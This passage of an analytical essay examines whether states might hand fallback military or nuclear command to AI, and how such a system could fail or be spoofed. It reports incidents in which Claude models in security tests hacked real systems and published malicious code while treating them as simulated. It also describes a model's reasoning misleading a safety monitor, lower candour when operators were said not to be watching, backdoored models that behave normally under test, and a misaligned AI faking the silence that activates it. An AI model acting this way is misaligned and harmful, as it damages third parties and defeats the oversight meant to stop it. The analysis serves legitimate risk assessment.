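Horowitz expects a state's confidence that it could retaliate to matter most, and names North Korea and "even Pakistan" as states that might find automation tempting. The arguments above suggest four criteria: whether the state fears a strike on its leaders, whether it doubts that its weapons would survive, whether its ruler distrusts the officers who would take over, and whether anything requires it to keep humans in control. The ratings are rough judgements about nuclear forces.

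| | Fears a leadership strike | Doubts its weapons would survive | Distrusts its officers | Bound to human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Strongly | Yes | Probably | No public promise |
| Pakistan | Somewhat | Yes | No, the army is in charge | No public promise |
| Russia | Strongly | Mostly not | Somewhat | No public promise |
| China | Strongly in the past | Less than before | Yes, recently | Promise of 2024 |
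| United States | Somewhat | No | No | Promises and a law |
| Britain | Strongly | No | No | Promise of 2022 |

North Korea is the state most likely to give fallback command to AI. Its 2022 law already calls for an automatic strike, and Kim Jong Un has more reason than most rulers to worry about both his enemies and his generals. North Korea could copy a published AI model, but it would struggle to build sensors and communications that could survive an American attack, and an AI that relied on a few vulnerable radars would make unreliable judgements. Russia has less need of such a system and would have less to build, since the modernised Perimeter command post can reportedly already work without an operator.

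Britain is the least likely state to give fallback command to AI, because its submarines and letters of last resort already provide for the loss of the government. An AI would replace the submarine commander, the one part of this arrangement that nobody in Britain seems worried about. The United States is almost as unlikely to do so because it has far more ways than Britain to keep a successor alive, though it also has much more money to spend on an alternative.

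Iran is the state to watch for conventional forces, because it has lost its leaders once, fights largely with drones and has made no relevant promise. So far it has continued to rely on human commanders. After the war of June 2025 it set up a Defense Council to speed up wartime decisions, and in August 2026 it appointed new commanders to most of the top posts, according to the Institute for the Study of War. No state has had a stronger motive to try an alternative to human command, so Iran's response is the best single piece of evidence against the forecast, though it may have lacked the time and equipment.

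Several developments would make the forecast more credible. A government might purge the officers who hold wartime authority and name no replacements, or withdraw the crews from its reserve command posts. It might test missiles that launch without any action by a crew after a simulated loss of headquarters. In a conventional war, the clearest sign would be drones that kept choosing new targets in coordination after everyone directing them was dead. It would be strong evidence against the forecast if North Korea or Russia had a real scare over its leaders' safety and responded, as Iran did, by promoting more generals.

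## What an AI fallback commander could get wrong, and what would limit it

An AI fallback commander would need a rule for when to take over. Perimeter's rule has two conditions, lost contact and signs of a nuclear explosion. Requiring both is much safer than requiring one if the faults that could falsely trigger them are unrelated, since unrelated faults rarely happen together, but these faults may be related.

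### One cause, two conditions

Suppose that during a crisis ordinary faults have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing false signs of an attack, and a 1 in 100 chance of cutting off leaders who are alive and well. If the two are independent, and each lasts long enough to overlap with the other, the chance of both is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

Now add a single event that would produce both at once, with a chance of 1 in 500. The total becomes

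200/100,000 + 1/100,000 = 201/100,000,

which is about 200 times greater. Over ten such crises, the chance of at least one false activation rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 percent. (All these numbers are invented.) Nearly all of the danger now comes from the shared cause, so making the ordinary faults rarer would barely help.

Conventional bombing of a capital is probably the most likely shared cause. It cuts cables and power lines, shakes the ground, and produces flashes and pressure waves. Radiation readings should distinguish it from a nuclear attack, unless the bombs hit a reactor or a nuclear weapons store. A large earthquake could also set off seismic sensors and break cables. If one network carries both warning data and leaders' messages, a fault in it could corrupt the data and block the messages.

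An exercise could also trigger a fallback commander by mistake. In the 1979 false alarm, a simulated attack appeared on live screens, but officers could still phone one another. An exercise for a fallback commander would have to simulate the loss of the leadership as well as the attack, so if the simulated data reached the live system, it could falsely meet both conditions for the commander to act.

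Engineers call these common-cause failures. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), a study of control systems in nuclear power plants, explains that they defeat redundancy because similar parts doing the same job in similar conditions can fail together. Using different kinds of parts makes such failures rarer but doesn't rule them out. This is a problem for a state that wants to put a copy of the same AI at each of ten sites. If three independent judges each misread one ambiguous warning in 100, all three will misread one in a million, but three identical copies given the same data could all misread nearly one in 100.

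### Imitated triggers

Someone might also deliberately create the conditions that activate the fallback. An enemy planning an attack would normally want it to stay dormant, but a third country or an armed group might want to activate it so that two rivals fight.

Cryptography protects well against forged orders, because a message signed with a secret key shows who sent it, but it can't show why messages have stopped. Leaders could send a signed message every ten minutes to show that they were still in command, but an attacker who blocked these messages would produce the same silence as the leaders' deaths. Blocking a signal is usually much easier than forging one, so the attacker can meet the first condition, silence, with little effort and has to fake only the explosion.

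Hruby and Miller (2021) warn in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that machine-learning systems are particularly vulnerable to inputs an adversary has designed to mislead them. An adversary can also corrupt the training data, which is often hard to detect until the system makes a mistake. IAPS describes a model that someone has altered to behave normally in tests but act against its operators when a chosen condition appears. For a fallback commander, the obvious condition would be the real loss of the leadership, which no test reproduces perfectly.

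A state planning a leadership strike could also fake evidence that the president was still alive, which might keep the fallback inactive after the real president was dead. The retired general Jack Shanahan warned in the Arms Control Association's journal that adversaries could fake audio or video of leaders speaking in a crisis. The natural defence is to require stronger proof from anyone who claims to be in charge, but the real president would also have to provide it.

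### Mistaking the real world for an exercise

In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models were given a fictional scenario and told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

The worst incident involved the model Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. It published malicious code in a public software library that programmers worldwide use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Throughout, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation.

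The model could recognise the evidence. When researchers showed each piece separately to fresh copies of the model, the copies classified 79 percent as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue its task.

Stronger evidence that the target was real changed the model's statements more than its actions. Researchers returned to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and added such evidence. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but still went ahead in roughly 45 percent, much as before. Only an explicit statement that the computer was on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the software by that route.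 Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 percent of runs.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a company it had identified as real. It treated the attack as authorized because it could reach the company's website from the exercise network and the company's name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Four separate runs made this mistake about the same company, which is worrying for a state that plans to rely on copies of one model to check each other.

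These incidents are relevant to fallback command partly because of how developers train such models. Anthropic suspects that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because much of their training takes place in simulations. This problem would be extreme for a nuclear fallback commander, because every nuclear attack in its training would be simulated.

An AI commander that mistook a real crisis for an exercise might issue a launch order on weak evidence, because exercises often require such orders and it would think nothing was at stake. If it had a working connection to the weapons, the order would take effect even though the system believed it was pretend. The system could also start a real war by mistaking an exercise for one.

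The comparison has limits. The models spent 10 to 34 hours on hacking tasks, with false information about their surroundings and without the safeguards of the released versions. Nobody had asked them to judge whether a war had begun. A military would train its system for one job and could send it authenticated notice of every exercise. Anthropic thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, and its newer models have improved. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 percent.

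The successor took those actions only after correctly concluding that the scene was simulated. A test of a fallback commander would have the same flaw, since a good result might show only how the system behaves when it suspects a test. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that a very capable model can misread its situation for hours, but we can infer little from them about how often a purpose-built commander would.

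### When contact resumes

Eisenhower's instructions lapsed as soon as anyone could reach the president or a successor. A general might recognise the voice on the line, but an AI would need proof of the caller's identity, most likely a code, and the leader who died may have been carrying it. If many possible successors hold codes, an enemy has more people to rob or capture, but if only a few do, the AI may reject a legitimate new president.

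An AI that accepts the proof might still fail to stop what it is doing. Researchers inserted a message into Mythos 5's run reminding it which systems were within its task. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since. A recall order that arrives during a busy campaign might similarly become less effective as the AI continues to act, so headquarters may need to keep repeating it or be able to cut the AI off from its weapons directly.

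The off switch may also fail, so an AI's willingness to stop is of limited use unless somebody has tested the mechanism for stopping it. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outsider's machine while looking for another way to finish.

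Contact may return to some units and not others, leaving a president in command of part of the force and an AI in command of the rest. Events may also move too fast for a message to arrive in time. The Modern War Institute describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority an autonomous system exercises "in the seconds before anyone can intervene". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that autonomy is most useful where communications are down, which is also where no human can step in. A fallback commander has this weakness by design, because it takes command only when communication links fail and a human needs a working link to take command back.

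### A commander with aims of its own

So far the failures have been accidental or caused by outsiders. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its operators did not intend, could benefit from taking over.

An AI that wanted control of armed forces would normally have to seize it, and officers would have every reason to resist. Dormant fallback authority would give it a lawful route to control. Once the leaders fell silent, its orders would carry valid codes and reach officers who generally presume that an authenticated order is lawful. The AI would therefore have a reason to welcome the leaders' silence. In Forethought's newsletter (2026), the analyst Stefan Torges notes that any line of succession gives those lower down an incentive to incapacitate those above, and that the incentive grows when the successor would inherit a force with no independent humans in it.

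The AI could bring about its own activation without harming anyone. It might report that the government was dead when only a communications link had failed, or fail to pass on evidence that the leaders were alive. If it also helped to run the communications network and interpret the warning sensors, it could influence both of the conditions for its activation. The estimate of 1 in 100,000 would then mean very little, because the AI could be a shared cause of both.

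There is no evidence that current models would do this. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents, and no attempt to evade oversight. But even a system trying only to finish its mission could have a reason to avoid hearing from people who might cancel it. When researchers said the operators would not read its answers, Mythos 5 admitted in 27 percent of them that its actions might cause real harm, compared with 13 percent otherwise. The effect is modest, but it suggests that the model was less candid with the people who could stop it.

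A misaligned system would need capabilities and access to do harm, and states could withhold both. They could keep the AI on an isolated computer, feed it data through one-way links, and store the launch codes in a separate device. If they also barred it from running the communications it monitors, it might still misjudge or misreport a silence, but it couldn't cause one. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, and called automated launch authority "relatively easy to proscribe".

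This reply is strong for nuclear weapons, because the AI would have no other work to do and would have few connections for a state to inspect. It is weaker for drones, since the AI might already direct most of the force while the leaders were alive. Withholding the capabilities an AI would need to scheme may also leave it unable to handle situations that nobody foresaw, and the ability to handle them was the main reason to prefer an AI to Perimeter's sensors.

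### Torges's three safeguards

Torges applies three safeguards from nuclear command to automated forces. He mostly has in mind AI that serves under a living commander, so not all of the safeguards suit a fallback commander.

Integrity of command means that forces act only on genuine orders. States achieve it with cryptographic signatures, secure software and vetted staff. These measures would stop an outsider from impersonating the fallback commander, but would do little about the commander's own mistakes. A missile crew can check that an order came from the top because nobody alters it on the way down. But an AI ordered to hold an island has to turn that order into many new ones, and Torges points out that it must sign those with its own key. Its mistaken orders would therefore also count as genuine.

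Containment limits how far one failure can spread. A state could divide its forces between systems with separate keys, buy the AI models from different suppliers, and separate the people who command the force from those who update the software. This suits a fallback commander because an AI that wrongly took over one drone squadron would do far less damage than one that took over all of them, and different models are less likely to make the same mistake at once. Containment helps less with nuclear weapons, because one submarine's missiles are enough to cause a catastrophe.

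Soundness of command puts a check on orders, either by requiring a second party to approve them or by letting subordinates refuse. Torges gives the example of the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis. It was under attack with depth charges and had no contact with Moscow, which put its officers in much the same position as a fallback commander. The American hunt for the submarine had probably caused both the explosions and the loss of contact. Three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire a nuclear torpedo, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.

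An AI can be a poor second party. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. The model's explanation had led the monitor to find nothing wrong. Any person or machine checking an AI fallback commander should probably look at the sensor readings before reading the AI's account of them.

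Torges expects commanders to accept integrity of command readily, since it protects their control. He thinks they will contest containment because it makes close coordination of their forces harder. He expects the most resistance to soundness of command, especially where a second person can refuse for any reason. The American record supports him. Attempts to require a second official's approval for a nuclear launch have all failed. The Air Force removed Major Harold Hering from missile duty, and eventually discharged him, for asking how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. But the military willingly adopted a narrow and predictable limit, the rule that two kinds of sensor should confirm an attack.

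His prediction needs some adjustment for a fallback. A check that applies only after a leader's death does not reduce his control while he is alive, so he has less reason to object to it on those grounds. But a ruler who chose an AI because he doubted that his generals would retaliate is not going to give those generals a veto. The safeguard with the best chance of stopping a mistaken launch is therefore likely to be missing in the states most tempted by an AI commander.

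### Limits on time, target and trigger

A state could arm the fallback only in a crisis, as Soviet leaders apparently did with Perimeter. This reduces the risk by less than it seems to, because crises are when false alarms and broken links are most likely. Suppose that a peacetime day carries one unit of risk and a crisis day carries ten, and that a state has two weeks of crisis a year. A system that is always on carries 351 + 140 = 491 units a year. One that is on only during the crisis carries 140. It is active for 4 percent of the year and keeps about 29 percent of the risk. (These numbers are also invented.)

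Narrow missions limit the damage after activation. Torges suggests that every order limit the place, time and type of target. For example, a drone force could keep intercepting missiles over its own territory without attacking anything abroad. The Opus 4.7 incident is somewhat encouraging. The model's instructions had not specified which systems it could attack. When researchers had the target's system display a notice forbidding access, the share of runs in which the model engaged with the company fell from about 69 to 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Coded locks on every weapon outside the mission would be safer still, because they don't depend on the model's cooperation.

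Torges also suggests that when the command channel goes silent, escalatory orders should stop by default while defensive and retaliatory ones continue. American bombers followed the rule for escalatory orders, returning to base unless they received an authenticated order to strike. But retaliation can't be grouped so easily with defence, because a launch meant as retaliation is a first strike if no attack really happened. Whether an attack happened is the judgement the fallback is most likely to get wrong.

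Setting a time limit on the fallback's power solves part of the problem of returning authority. If the power lapses after 24 hours, nobody has to reach the AI, prove who they are or persuade it to stop. This requires only a clock that the AI can't change. But an enemy who knows the limit can wait for it to pass. A time limit would be valuable in a conventional campaign that might last for weeks, but it would do almost nothing to prevent a nuclear launch in the first hour.

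Recall works for drones and bombers, but not for missiles in flight. War on the Rocks sets out one argument against allowing recall, which is that a threat is fully credible only if nobody can call the weapon back. That argument is weaker for a fallback, because the leaders could order a recall only if they were still alive, in which case the fallback should never have taken over. An enemy might capture a successor and force him to order a recall, but this risk seems small compared with the benefit of being able to stop a mistaken war.

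Of these limits, only a human crew could stop a nuclear launch after the AI had decided on it. Hruby and Miller judged automated retaliatory launch "highly risky" and recommended against it altogether. Perimeter's duty crew shows that a state can automate nearly everything else and still leave the final step to people. How much of a check the crew provides depends on what it knows. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that someone who doesn't understand why a system recommended a strike cannot meaningfully authorise it. A useful crew would need its own sensors, a radio that picks up civilian broadcasts, enough time to use both, and permission not to launch. But a state that trusted a crew with all this would already have most of a human fallback commander, and would need the AI much less.
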